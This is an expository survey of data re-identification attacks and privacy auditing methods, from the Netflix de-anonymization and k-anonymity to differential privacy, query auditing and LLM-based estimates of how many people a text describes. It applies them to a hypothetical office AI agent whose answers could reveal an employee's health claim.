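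*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) assumes that an attacker knows roughly how and when the target rated a few films. A colleague could learn this in casual conversation. Any rating the attacker already knows helps identify the target, and identifying the target reveals the other ratings. A rating of the same film can therefore be a quasi-identifier for one subscriber and a secret for another.

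Their program gives every record in the dataset a score:

score = Σ w(i) × s(i), with w(i) = 1 / log n(i).

The sum covers the films that the attacker knows about. The term s(i) measures how well the record's rating and date for film i match what the attacker knows, and n(i) is the number of subscribers who rated that film. An obscure film therefore counts for more than a popular one. The program accepts the record with the highest score only if its score exceeds the next highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Because the score is a sum, one wrong rating does not rule out the right record.

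The attack singled out 99 percent of records using eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days. With only two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, it singled out 68 percent. Without dates, it singled out 84 percent of subscribers using eight ratings, six of them correct, if the films were outside the 500 most popular.

So few ratings are enough because subscribers' records have little in common. Suppose that no other record agrees with the target's on more than 55 percent of the target's ratings. The chance that a given record matches m randomly chosen ratings is then at most 0.55ᵐ. With N records, the chance that at least one wrong record matches is at most

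N × 0.55ᵐ.

For N = 480,189 subscribers, this bound falls below 5 percent at m = 27 ratings, and ten times as many subscribers would require only four more ratings. The bound is cautious, and the experiments needed far fewer ratings because rare films and exact dates are more distinctive.

Netflix had published the records of fewer than one in eight subscribers, so the target's record might have been missing, just as many Cambridge residents were missing from the voter list. To test this case, Narayanan and Shmatikov removed the target's record and ran the program again. The program usually reported correctly that there was no match.

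They also compared the dataset with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb and found two apparent matches. These two records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidate, while for nearly all the other users the lead was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two identities. One of the records contained private ratings of political and religious films, from which a reader could guess the subscriber's views.

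### Too many attributes for k-anonymity

A cautious data holder could treat every attribute as a quasi-identifier and generalise all of them. Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, shows why this fails when there are many attributes. Suppose each of d independent attributes gives only a range that covers a fraction f of the population. The chance that a random person fits all d ranges is x = fᵈ. If at least one of N people fits a combination of ranges, the probability that somebody else fits it too is

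1 − N x (1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − x)ᴺ).

With f = ½, each attribute is only as informative as the answer to a yes-or-no question that divides the population evenly. For 300 million people, roughly the population of the United States, the formula gives a probability of k = 2 of 99.9 percent with 25 such attributes, 46 percent with 28, 13 percent with 30 and 0.4 percent with 35.

Real attributes are often correlated, so it takes more of them to single someone out. Aggarwal concludes that holders of such data must either suppress most of it or give up anonymity. In smaller populations, far fewer attributes are enough to single someone out. Four yes-or-no facts have 16 possible combinations, which is more than the number of people in the Leeds office.

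### Clues in the choice of what to hide

Cohen's example of the blanked "old" entries showed how a program that hides only as much as it must can reveal what it hid. In *Anonymization-Based Attacks in Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing*, Wong, Fu and colleagues call exploiting this a *minimality attack* and show that it can also reveal a diagnosis.

In their example, a hospital requires that no more than half the patients in any group have HIV. Two patients, Andre and Kim, were born in November 1930, and five others were born that December. The hospital publishes all seven as one group born in "November or December", two of whom have HIV. A reader might put Andre's chance of having HIV at two in seven.

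But the program would have kept the months apart if both groups had met the rule. The five December patients would have met it even if both HIV cases were among them, so the November group must have broken it. That group has only two people, Andre and Kim, and could break the rule only if both have HIV, so the reader now knows their diagnoses.

A stricter rule may not help. If the hospital had allowed HIV in at most a third of each group, a merger could still reveal that two out of three people in the smaller group had it. Wong and colleagues also tried the attack on the Adult records, with low schooling as the sensitive fact. Where it worked, the attacker's confidence averaged about 90 percent, although the rule was meant to limit it to 50 percent. The calculation took less than three minutes.

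An agent's answer can leak information in the same way. Suppose the Leeds agent gives a claimant's role and year of joining if at least two people share both, and otherwise gives only the role, and the manager knows this rule. The agent reports a cancer claim by "an engineer", which fits four people. Two of them joined in 2023, and the agent would have given the year if either had made the claim. The manager can therefore rule them both out, which leaves two candidates. An auditor who only counted the engineers would still report k = 4.

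Wong and colleagues propose forming the groups without looking at the sensitive values, then changing some of those values where a group breaks the rule. This stops the minimality attack, but the published table then contains some false values. It also does not stop Cohen's *downcoding attack*, which restores detail that the program removed from the quasi-identifiers.

Cohen's main example has records in ten clusters, with k = 10. Most records lie close to the centre of their cluster on every attribute, but about one in ten is scattered widely. If a cluster contains exactly ten people, one of them scattered, the program publishes ten identical rows. For each attribute, the rows give a narrow range if all ten people fit it and a wide range if the scattered person does not. An attacker can see from this which of the scattered person's attributes lie outside the narrow range, and with many attributes,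 that pattern describes only one person.

The attacker needs only the program's hierarchy of ranges and a general idea of how the data is distributed, with no outside information about any individual. Cohen uses this attack in a proof about methods that have fixed hierarchies and generalise no more than necessary. For some kinds of data, the attack exposes a constant fraction of the rows under any of these methods. A second proof covers every attribute of every row but requires more contrived data.

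The proofs do not show how often these failures happen in practice. Cohen did not test the attack on real anonymising software and knew of no free package that guarantees to remove as little detail as possible.

### Singling out

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, and it names "singling out" as one way to identify a person. An EU advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, concluded that k-anonymity removes this risk and that differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results, may not. In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, Cohen and Nissim (2019) conclude that differential privacy removes the risk and k-anonymity does not.

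They start with *isolation*, which means giving a description that fits exactly one person in a dataset. This is sometimes possible by luck alone. In a dataset of 365 random people, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person with probability

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37 percent.

Isolation therefore matters only when it happens much more often than it would by chance. A description as specific as "a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March" would almost never fit exactly one of 365 random people. Cohen and Nissim count it as singling out when an attacker can use published data to produce descriptions this specific that still often isolate someone.

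A k-anonymous table makes this possible. Each group comes with a description that fits at least k people in the data, and if the table is detailed, that description is already very rare in the wider population. Take a group of exactly k people. The attacker adds an arbitrary condition that each of them has a 1/k chance of meeting. The chance that exactly one of them meets it is

(1 − 1/k)ᵏ⁻¹,

which is 42 percent for k = 4 and approaches 37 percent as k grows. Since the longer description is at least as rare as the original one, chance cannot explain this success rate. l-diversity and t-closeness fail in the same way.

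This attacker does not learn a name and cannot tell which guesses are right. Cohen accepts that such attacks can be unsatisfying, and uses downcoding to build a stronger one that produces many descriptions, each almost certain to fit exactly one person. Even the weaker attack seriously undermines the claim that k-anonymity takes data outside the GDPR, though it threatens any particular patient much less than an attack by someone who knows their birth date.

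### The defenders' reply

People who use these methods reply that most published attacks succeeded against data that was not properly protected. Cohen reports that El Emam and colleagues made this criticism in a systematic review of attacks on health data, and found no convincing evidence of failure where data holders had followed existing standards. Other defenders add that an attack by specialist researchers is weak evidence of what ordinary people could do.

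Both of the best-known attacks fit this description. The Massachusetts commission removed direct identifiers but left exact birth dates. The Netflix data was not k-anonymous for any k above 1. Netflix said it had altered the data, but Narayanan and Shmatikov checked two acquaintances' records and found at most 1 of 306 ratings changed in one and 5 of 229 in the other. By contrast, the US government exercise on coarsened hospital records produced only two correct matches.

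Cohen answers with a dataset that experts prepared according to the rules. Harvard and MIT published records of 476,532 students who used their online course platform, EdX. They set k = 5 to comply with FERPA, the US law on student records, and required 2-diversity for final grades. For each course separately, they grouped students by gender, birth year, country, enrolment and number of forum posts. They also grouped students by the full list of courses taken.

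Nobody had checked these attributes in combination, and together they made 33,925 students (7.1 percent) unique. Many students had left personal details blank, so an attacker could be sure of a student's uniqueness for only 1.9 percent of all students. Even the list of courses, which the team had made 5-anonymous, was unique for 245 students. Cohen suspects that the team later deleted rows, which broke up groups it had already formed.

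The team had also not treated course certificates as quasi-identifiers, although students could display them on LinkedIn. Cohen bought a one-month LinkedIn subscription for $119.95, searched by hand for 135 students and identified three. The records showed that each had failed to complete a course. Cohen was 90 to 95 percent confident in these matches but could not confirm them because an ethics board had ruled out contacting the students. Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted version.

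Three out of 135 is a low success rate, especially since Cohen had chosen those 135 because they were easy to distinguish. So the defenders are right that careful preparation makes attacks by strangers much harder. But the EdX case shows that experts can follow the rules and still overlook a combination of attributes or a public source. Powar and Beresford conclude that nobody can list every possible link in advance, and that data holders should manage the risk instead of promising to eliminate it.

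An office agent, however, often writes for someone who knows the people involved. FERPA's standard covers only readers without "personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances". The Leeds manager has that knowledge, so he or she may be able to identify the engineer even if strangers rarely could.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* does not depend on guessing what the attacker knows. It limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of an analysis. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

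Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. A common relaxation adds a very small number δ to the right-hand side. Ganta and colleagues explain that readers will reach almost the same conclusions whether or not a particular person's data is included, no matter what those readers already know. They prove that this also holds for the relaxed version.

Under the *composition rule* for repeated releases, two analyses with privacy parameters ε₁ and ε₂ together have a parameter of at most ε₁ + ε₂. Their δ values also add up. k-anonymity has no such rule, which is why two Leeds files with k = 4 could together identify one person.

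Suppose the company wants to publish the office's average health claim with ε = 1. It caps each person's claims at £12,000, so one person can change the average for 12 people by at most £1,000. It adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of £1,000, which satisfies the definition. The average size of the error is also £1,000, so the answer is rough for such a small office. For 1,200 people, the same method would give an average error of only £10.

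Suppose the manager knows the exact claims of the other 11 people, and thinks it equally likely that the engineer claimed nothing or the full £12,000. An exact average would reveal which is true. The noisy average can raise the probability of the large claim to at most e/(1 + e), or 73 percent. If the company published four such averages, each with ε = 1, the total would be ε = 4 and the maximum probability would rise to 98 percent. The company therefore has to set a limit on the total ε and stop answering when it reaches that limit.

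This works for an average, because a slightly wrong average is still useful, but not for a sentence about one claimant. If the engineer who joined in 2019 had made no cancer claim, a truthful agent would never write that they had, so the probability of that sentence would be 0. Under the definition, its probability when the claim is real can be at most e^ε × 0, which is also 0. The relaxed version of the definition raises that limit to δ.

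The agent could write the sentence only if it sometimes invented a cancer claim, which neither managers nor staff would want. With ε = 1 and equal error rates, it could report a claim at most 73 percent of the time when one existed, and would have to report one at least 27 percent of the time when none did.

The definition also rules out much vaguer sentences. "One large claim explains the increase" could refer to any of the 12 staff, but whether it is true still depends on one person's data. An auditor who used differential privacy to test an agent's answers would therefore reject many that identify nobody.

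An auditor also cannot calculate ε from a finished answer. An average of £3,100 looks the same whether or not the company added noise to it, because differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produced the number. To rely on differential privacy, the company would have to give the agent only noisy statistics and no access to individual rows. The agent would never see the claim that began in March, but it also could not help with any task that requires looking up one employee's leave.

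## Checking a set of query results instead of a table

An agent that can read exact records usually looks up a few rows, picks out some of the columns and reports what it found, so its final answer is closer to a database query result than to a published table. Database researchers call such a result a *view*. *Checking for k-Anonymity Violation by Views* (Yao, Wang and Jajodia, 2005) describes how to test several views together for k-anonymity violations.

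### Possible tables and association covers

The test starts from a private *base table* and a set of views that the data holder has released. Each view selects some rows of the base table, keeps some columns and drops repeated rows. The secret is the pairing of a name with a sensitive value, such as "John" with "obesity".

An outsider knows the views, the queries that produced them and the column headings of the base table. Many base tables could have produced the same views. If a pair appears in all of them, the outsider can be certain that it is in the real one.

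Often the outsider can only narrow down the facts. An *association cover* is a set of pairs, all about one person, such that every possible table contains at least one of them. For example, if (John, cold) and (John, obesity) form a cover, John must have a cold, obesity or both. Yao and colleagues define a set of views as violating k-anonymity if anyone has a cover with fewer than k pairs.

Their first example has three people:

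| Name | Job | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| George | Manager | Cold |
| John | Manager | Obesity |
| Bill | Lawyer | HIV |

The data holder releases one view with names and jobs, and another with jobs and problems. The first view shows that Bill is the only lawyer, and the second has a row for a lawyer with HIV. Every table consistent with the two views therefore contains (Bill, HIV), so that pair is a cover of size one and the views violate 2-anonymity. George and John are better protected because they are both managers, and a manager may have a cold or obesity. The smallest cover for each of them has two pairs.

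Views can also leak when they have no column in common. In another example, the data holder releases the names of people who earn more than 80K, the names of people who earn less than 105K, and the problems of people who earn between 80K and 100K. Anyone in the third view must be on both lists of names. Only John is on both, so the one problem in the third view, obesity, must be his.

### Counting facts and counting people

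Sweeney's k counts the people who could fit a record, while the k in this test by Yao and colleagues counts the possible facts about a person whose name the reader already knows. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2009) call the first property *indistinguishability* and the second *uncertainty*, and treat them as independent.

Bob, the hospital patient, had indistinguishability without uncertainty, because he could not be told apart from the other three patients in his group but all four had cancer. A person can also have uncertainty without indistinguishability. If the data holder released names with jobs and, separately, a list of the three problems with no names or jobs attached, Bill would be identifiable as the only lawyer but could have any of the three problems.

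The cover count is therefore closer to distinct l-diversity than to k-anonymity, and like distinct l-diversity it ignores how likely each possibility is.

In *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange*, Miklau and Suciu propose a stricter test, which a view fails if it discloses any information about a secret. Yao and colleagues object that the paper's measure of disclosure is a total over all the secret pairs, so it can be small even when the leak about one person is severe.

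In *Privacy in Database Publishing*, Deutsch and Papakonstantinou ask whether releasing one more view could change anyone's beliefs about the secret, given the views already released. This test suits an agent that has already answered several questions. In their example, a conference has four reviewers and wants to hide who reviewed a certain paper. At first, any non-empty group of reviewers is possible, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 options. The organisers then publish the members of each subcommittee and the papers assigned to it. Only two reviewers sit on the subcommittee for that paper, so 2² − 1 = 3 options remain. A reader who also knows that every paper has exactly two reviewers is left with one option.

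The new views fail this test, but they would have passed if all four reviewers had sat on the same subcommittee. The test is probably too strict for an office agent because, like differential privacy, it would reject many answers that identify nobody.

### The Leeds sources as views

We can treat the Leeds files as views of one base table with a row for each of the 12 staff, showing their name, role, year of joining, month of absence and claim type. The directory keeps the name, role and year. The claims file keeps the role, claim type and month, and the leave file keeps the year and month. We will call the engineer who joined in 2019 Asha.

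The claims file contains a row for an engineer with a cancer claim and an absence from March. Some row of the base table must have produced it, and the other two views determine the rest of that row:

1. The leave file has only one entry for March, and its year is 2019. The person in the row therefore joined in 2019.
2. The directory has only one engineer who joined in 2019, so the person is Asha.

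Every possible table contains (Asha, cancer), which is a cover of size one.

This reasoning should start from the claim, because Yao and colleagues warn that taking each name and counting the claims that could belong to it can miss violations. Suppose one view contains a single name and another contains two problems. Counting problems per name gives two, which looks safe for k = 2. But there is only one person, who must have both problems. A correct check takes every row of every view and finds all the full rows that could have produced it. The views violate k-anonymity if those full rows all have the same name and contain fewer than k different sensitive values.

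The result for the three Leeds files shows what the agent can work out. The manager has only the directory and the agent's final answer, which is a view with one row (engineer, 2019, March, cancer). Those two views also give a cover of size one.

If the agent had written only that an engineer made a cancer claim, the two ways of counting would give different results. Four people fit that description, so an auditor who required a matching set of five would reject the answer. But none of the four has a small cover, because each might have made some other claim or none. An auditor who required five possible facts per person would therefore approve the answer, provided the insurer accepts at least five types of claim. An auditor needs both counts because the first measures the risk of re-identification and the second measures the risk of attribute disclosure.

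### How hard the check is

Yao and colleagues measure how the checking time grows with the number of rows in the views. If no rule connects one column to another, the time is polynomial, growing roughly as nᴺ for N views with up to n rows each. The three Leeds views have at most 12³ = 1,728 combinations of rows. Three similar views for a company with 50,000 staff would have about 10¹⁴ combinations, although matching rows on shared columns avoids checking most of them. Because the number of views is the exponent, many small answers can be harder to check than one large file.

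The check becomes much harder if the outsider knows a *functional dependency*, a rule that the value in one column determines the value in another. In one example, the rule is that each person has only one medical problem, and the data holder releases these two views:

| Charge | People with this charge | Problems with this charge |
|---|---|---|
| 20K | George, John | cold, obesity |
| 30K | John, Bill | obesity, HIV |

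Without the rule, George could have a cold or obesity, Bill could have obesity or HIV, and John could have any of the three. With the rule, John's one problem must appear at both charges, so he has obesity, by the same elimination as in the intersection attack. Then only George can have the cold, and only Bill can have HIV.

Such rules make the check harder because settling one row restricts the others. Deciding whether a cover smaller than k exists is NP-hard with a single dependency across two views and Σ₂ᵖ-complete with two dependencies, so the general problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Σ₂ᵖ is a class one level above NP, made up of problems of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" Here, the choice is a small set of pairs that must overlap every possible table. Even confirming that a proposed set is a cover can be coNP-complete, because the auditor must rule out every possible table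 that avoids the set.

The check is still easy when each person has one row, the views keep all rows, and only one chain of shared columns connects names to sensitive values. The auditor can then join the views along that chain and count the sensitive values linked to each name. The Leeds files don't meet these conditions because two chains connect the directory to the claims file, one directly through role and the other through the leave file by year and month.

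An auditor could still run the faster check that ignores dependencies. A dependency only removes possible tables, so any cover found without it remains a cover, and the result for Asha stands. But the faster check may miss a small cover, which could lead the auditor to give a false pass.

Yao and colleagues also offer a *conservative check*, which never misses a violation but can reject safe views. It looks for sensitive values that can be swapped without changing what the outsider sees. In their example, a view of salaries and problems lists cold and obesity at 100K and HIV at 150K. Cold and obesity are interchangeable, so neither causes a violation for k = 2. HIV can't be swapped with either, so the check flags it. For larger k, each value must be interchangeable with k − 1 others.

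In the Leeds claims file, only the cancer claim appears with "engineer" and "March", so the check flags it. If all 12 absences began in different months, no two claim types would be interchangeable, and the check would flag every claim.

### Limits of the method

The method covers only views that select rows and columns from a single base table. An agent's answers often rely on calculations it doesn't cover. For example, "the largest claim" is a maximum, "the only absence" depends on a count, and "costs rose by a tenth" compares two totals. The views also drop duplicate rows, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping them may disclose more.

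Treating the Leeds files as views of one table assumes that they cover the same 12 people and record the same dates. If the leave file included a contractor who was missing from the directory, the second step of the derivation could identify the wrong person.

The method also assumes the base table does not change. But a leave file changes whenever someone falls ill, and a reader who compares this week's answer with last week's can see what the new entry added.

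### Safe answers that combine

Even when the data stays the same, two harmless answers can reveal a third fact. Suppose the manager asks for the engineers' total health claims and the agent reports £13,100 for four people. The next day the manager asks for the total for engineers who joined after 2019, and the agent reports £1,100 for three people. The difference, £12,000, is Asha's claim. Statisticians call this *differencing*.

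The combination can be harder to spot. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, gives an example with four secret values, w, x, y and z, each of which is 0 or 1. They could record whether each of four people made a cancer claim. Someone asks for three counts and learns that

x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1.

The last two equations show that x = y, so the first becomes 2x + w = 1. Since every value is 0 or 1, x must be 0 and w must be 1. Then y = 0 and z = 1. Each of the three counts covers at least two people, but together they reveal all four values. If the values could be any real numbers, the equations would have infinitely many solutions and wouldn't determine any of the four values.

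Shmatikov distinguishes *offline auditing*, which looks for breaches in a finished series of answers, from *online auditing*, which checks each question before answering it. Approving an agent's final answer before the recipient reads it requires online auditing. To catch differencing, the auditor also needs the earlier answers. These will not be in the trace of the current task if the manager asked the first question yesterday, or if a colleague asked it. The company would have to keep a record of answers across tasks and treat recipients who might talk to each other as one recipient.

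### When a refusal reveals the secret

An online auditor can refuse to answer a dangerous question, but the refusal itself may leak information. Kenthapadi (2006) reports that earlier work overlooked this problem, and that attackers could use some previously proposed auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database.

Shmatikov explains the problem with an example from Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three numbers and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses to answer. The largest must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, revealing it would not show which of the three numbers it was. If it were exactly 5, all three would be 5, and answering would reveal them. The auditor has a reason to refuse only in the second case, so the user learns from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

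The same thing can happen in ordinary conversation. Suppose the manager asks the agent, one engineer at a time, whether that person made a cancer claim. If the agent says no three times and then declines to answer, the manager knows whose claim it was.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes fixing this with a *simulatable* auditor, meaning one whose refusals someone without access to the data could predict from the questions so far and the answers already given. The user then learns nothing new about the data from a refusal. One way to achieve this is to refuse whenever the new answer would be revealing for some data consistent with the earlier answers. After giving a sum of 15, such an auditor always refuses to give the largest number, even if the numbers are 2, 4 and 9. Likewise, the agent would have to decline the manager's question for all four engineers.

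This makes the auditor refuse many harmless questions. With yes-or-no facts, it would have to refuse every count, because a count of cancer claims among four engineers could always turn out to be four. Shmatikov notes that one apparent fix is to look at the actual data before deciding, but a refusal based on the data can leak information about it. Kenthapadi's thesis also introduces a probabilistic definition of partial disclosure, intended to overcome the limitations of the earlier definition.

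An audit of an agent's answers has the same problem if the recipient can tell that an answer failed the audit. Suppose the Leeds manager usually gets a full explanation of health costs but gets a privacy notice this year. The notice suggests that one identifiable person caused the increase. To avoid this, the company could decide the level of detail from the question alone, for example by always giving only the total for an office of 12. The manager would then get less detail even in years when every claim was for an eye test.

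### Checking outputs at secure research facilities

Staff at secure research facilities already check query results before release. Researchers analyse confidential records inside the facility and may take out only the tables, graphs and models that staff approve. According to DARE UK's *SACRO*, two experts typically check each output, which is expensive and can cause delays.

The main rule is a minimum count. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), which guides British producers of official statistics, treats counts of one and two as usually risky. It recommends merging categories first, and hiding small counts if merging isn't possible. If the table also gives totals, the producer must hide some other counts too, so that readers can't work out the small ones by subtraction.

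In tables of amounts, such as turnover or insurance claims, each total needs at least n contributors, where n is typically between two and five. A *dominance rule* also requires the contributions left after removing the m largest to add up to at least p percent of the largest one. Typically, m is 2 or 3 and p is 10, 15 or 20. For trade statistics, British law requires at least five returns behind any figure.

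Suppose the four Leeds engineers claimed £12,000, £500, £400 and £200. Their total of £13,100 has four contributors, so it meets a minimum of three or four. With m = 2, the remainder is £600, which is below the £1,200 threshold (10 percent of the largest claim), so the total fails the dominance rule. The engineer who claimed £500 could subtract that from the total and conclude that no colleague claimed more than £12,600, which is only 5 percent above Asha's actual claim of £12,000.

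Statistics Iceland's rules set the minimum number of contributors at between five and ten. They also cap the share of a group that may fall into one category at between 85 and 95 percent, which helps prevent homogeneity attacks. The minimum can be as low as three for data on firms, but only if the researcher has not linked that data to outside sources. An agent that joins several sources would not qualify for that exception.

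### Where the minimum counts come from

Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, argues that three is the only minimum group size with an objective basis. A figure about one person reveals that person's value. With two people, each can subtract their own value and learn the other's. With three, nobody can do this unless two of them cooperate.

Higher minimums are meant to make differencing harder, but Ritchie calls the choice of any particular number subjective. In 2003 a research facility at the UK's Office for National Statistics raised its minimum from three to ten. Its staff had run simulations, now lost, which suggested that differencing rarely succeeded with a minimum above five or six. Ten left a margin and was acceptable to researchers. Other facilities then adopted it, largely because it was common. Secure facilities in the British public sector now use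 minimums from three to thirty.

No minimum count rules out differencing. Ritchie points out that for any table there is a second one that would leave a count of one after subtraction. In his example, one table describes 150 residents and another describes the 143 who own their homes. Subtracting the second from the first gives a table of the seven who don't, with several counts of one or two. Only a minimum count of 35 would prevent this for these tables.

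A higher minimum can even create a problem. Suppose the facility publishes a table of residents' education, hiding counts below five and adjusting the totals to match. For people aged 60 to 64, the table shows 36 without a degree, a hidden number with a degree, and a total of 36. Another table gives the true total of 40, so a reader can work out that the hidden number is four. With a minimum of three, the facility would have published the four. Whether this is a failure depends on the aim, since four is not one of the dangerous counts but the facility had meant to hide it.

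Percentages can also reveal small counts. Ritchie's example is a group of 12 people that is 92 percent white, which means that exactly one is not. An agent could easily reveal a count this way. If it wrote that 92 percent of the Leeds office had made no cancer claim, anyone who knew the office had 12 staff could work out that one of them had made a claim.

Statistical offices can reduce the risk of differencing by planning their tables together and using the same categories every time. Research facilities have less control because each researcher asks for different tables. Ritchie says most facilities accept some risk of differencing and weigh it against the benefit of publishing. An agent that answers whatever a manager asks is in a similar position, though a company could limit its answers to fixed categories.

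The Government Analysis Function advises keeping n, m and p secret, because knowing them weakens the protection. Secrecy may be enough for a table published once a year, but an agent's users could work out its thresholds by asking similar questions and noting which ones it refused. Simulatable auditing suits an agent better, because its refusals would reveal nothing about the data even to users who knew the rule.

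### Semi-automated checking

*Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes a set of tools that helps facility staff with these checks. Researchers replace their usual commands for making tables and fitting models with versions from a package called acro. The package runs the analysis and checks the result against limits the facility has set for that dataset. It can also hide small counts and recalculate the totals. Researchers can ask for an exception if they think a flagged output is safe, and staff review everything in a separate viewer before deciding.

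The tools group outputs by type of risk. For example, a pie chart and a table of counts disclose the same information, so the same checks apply to both. A limited number of rules can therefore cover many kinds of output.

One facility, the Grampian Data Safe Haven, ran SACRO on files from past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker, but its staff wanted it to cover more types of analysis. Adoption has been gradual. UK Data Service staff still checked every output from the service's secure laboratory by hand when its *SOCRATES* project began testing semi-automated checks in August 2025.

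A company could put a similar package between its agent and the connected sources, since acro checks each query as it runs, when the number of people behind each figure is still available. In the Leeds example, both of the agent's lookups returned a single row, so the package would have flagged them. But agents look up single rows for many legitimate reasons, and a flag on a lookup doesn't show whether the detail will reach the final answer. An answer can also be unsafe when no lookup is flagged, because two groups of four can have only one member in common, as the Leeds engineers and the staff who joined in 2019 do.

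A human would still need to check the final answer. SACRO's rules cover statistics, not text, so researchers can attach text files only as "unsupported outputs" for staff to read.

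## Counting how many people fit a free-text answer

A package that checks queries can count the rows behind a figure, but a final answer is only text. To apply a minimum count to it, an auditor has to work out which facts it gives about a person and how many people those facts fit. If there is no list of candidates to search, the auditor can only estimate that number. The usual estimate is

k = n × p,

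where n is the size of a population and p is the share of it that fits the whole description. Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, give the example of a woman in the US, a description that fits about 170 million people. If she also says that she plays tennis, it fits about 11 million. Naming a town and an age would shrink the number much further.

### Ranking candidates against a text

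An earlier method, from *Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (Morris, Chiu and colleagues, 2022), did need a list of candidates. It uses a model trained to match Wikipedia biographies to the profiles of 728,321 people. The method masks a biography one word at a time, always choosing the word whose removal most lowers the probability the model gives the right profile. It stops when at least K other people rank above the right one, with K chosen in advance. This catches clues that a search for names would miss, such as "She" and "women's" in the biography of a Japanese fencer. Masking only the names of people, places and organisations left about 80 percent of the biographies identifiable.

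A rank does not measure how many people fit the text. It depends on the model that does the ranking. When the program masked biographies until one model no longer ranked the right person first, a second model still identified the right person for 60.5 percent of them. The rank also depends on who else is on the list, and Morris and colleagues note that the same text might need different masking if the other profiles changed.

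Some later work attacks the text directly. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) describes a program that uses background documents to guess masked words, and *AgentDoxx* (2026) covers agents that search the web. Other researchers have tried to estimate k.

### BRANCH

Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, estimate k without a list of people. Their method, BRANCH, relies on what a language model has learned about population statistics. In their example, a post reveals that its writer lives in a place called Townsbridge, works in tech, is a mother and has no landlord. BRANCH handles it in five steps:

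1. The model selects the *disclosures*, meaning the personal facts in the text, that public statistics could plausibly cover.
2. It puts them in an order that makes each share easy to find. Places come first. "Works in tech" comes before "woman", because statistics on the gender of tech workers are easier to find than statistics on how many women work in tech.
3. For each fact, it decides which of the earlier facts affect its probability. The share of mothers may be different among tech workers, but the model assumes that it doesn't depend on housing. The result is a *Bayesian network*, a map of which facts depend on which.
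4. It turns each fact into a query, such as "percentage of Townsbridge residents working in Tech THAT are mothers", and answers it with a number and a confidence score. It can split up a hard query. For example, the share of people without a landlord is the share who own their home plus the share who live with their parents. If its confidence is low, it simplifies the query and tries again.
5. An ordinary program multiplies the answers.

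Suppose Townsbridge has 50,000 residents, of whom 10 percent work in tech. If 20 percent of those tech workers are mothers and 60 percent of residents have no landlord, then

k = 50,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 600.

The third step matters because facts about a person are often related. The writer of one post is on the autism spectrum and has social anxiety. A model that reasoned without BRANCH used a social anxiety rate of 10 percent, but the rate among people on the spectrum is about 50 percent, and that mistake alone makes k five times too small.

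### Accuracy of the estimates

Zheng and colleagues collected 220 documents: 180 posts from the forum site Reddit (50 of them synthetic) and 40 conversations between users and chatbots. Each document contained about four disclosures. Annotators worked out a reference value of k for each document by looking up statistics and building a Bayesian network by hand. To check this procedure, they applied it to 100 groups whose real size was known from censuses and university records, and were off by 22 percent on average.

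An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a factor of five of the reference value. If the reference was 500, anything from 100 to 2,500 was accurate. On the 106 test documents, the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model were:

| | BRANCH | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of five | 72.6% | 59.1% |
| k more than five times too high | 12.2% | 24.4% |
| k more than five times too low | 15.2% | 16.5% |

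In *chain-of-thought prompting*, the model reasons step by step without building a Bayesian network. Much of BRANCH's advantage comes from modelling how facts depend on each other. With GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, BRANCH's accuracy fell from 67.0 to 54.8 percent when it treated all facts as independent.

The task is also hard for people. Two annotators' estimates for the same posts were within a factor of five of each other 78.8 percent of the time, so BRANCH does not do much worse than people.

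A factor of five is a wide margin for an audit, though. An estimate of 20 counts as accurate even if only four people fit. An auditor who wants at least five people to fit would have to require an estimate of at least 25 to allow for that margin, and some estimates are off by more than a factor of five. Only 40.4 percent of the o3-mini estimates were within a factor of two.

Overestimates of k matter most because they can let a risky answer pass the audit. In the 12 percent of cases where BRANCH seriously understated the risk, its k was typically about 29 times too high. Just under a third of these cases, or just under 4 percent of all estimates, involved descriptions that actually fitted fewer than ten people.

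### Variance as a warning

Running the method several times can reveal some of these errors. Zheng and colleagues ran BRANCH with GPT-4o five times on each Reddit post in the test set and measured how much the estimates varied relative to their mean. They found that 86 percent of estimates were accurate when variation was below average, compared with 49 percent when it was above average. Variation was also high for 83 percent of the most serious understatements of risk. An auditor could send answers with unstable estimates to a human reviewer, though many of the estimates reviewed would turn out to be accurate.

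A model's stated uncertainty is probably a weaker guide. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for a best guess and a range of likely values for figures such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The guesses were about as good as an average of five randomly chosen people or companies, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Most of the questions asked for averages instead of shares of a population, so the results may not fully apply to k. BRANCH benefits somewhat from stated confidence, since its accuracy with o3-mini fell to 68.7 percent when it no longer simplified the queries the model was unsure about.

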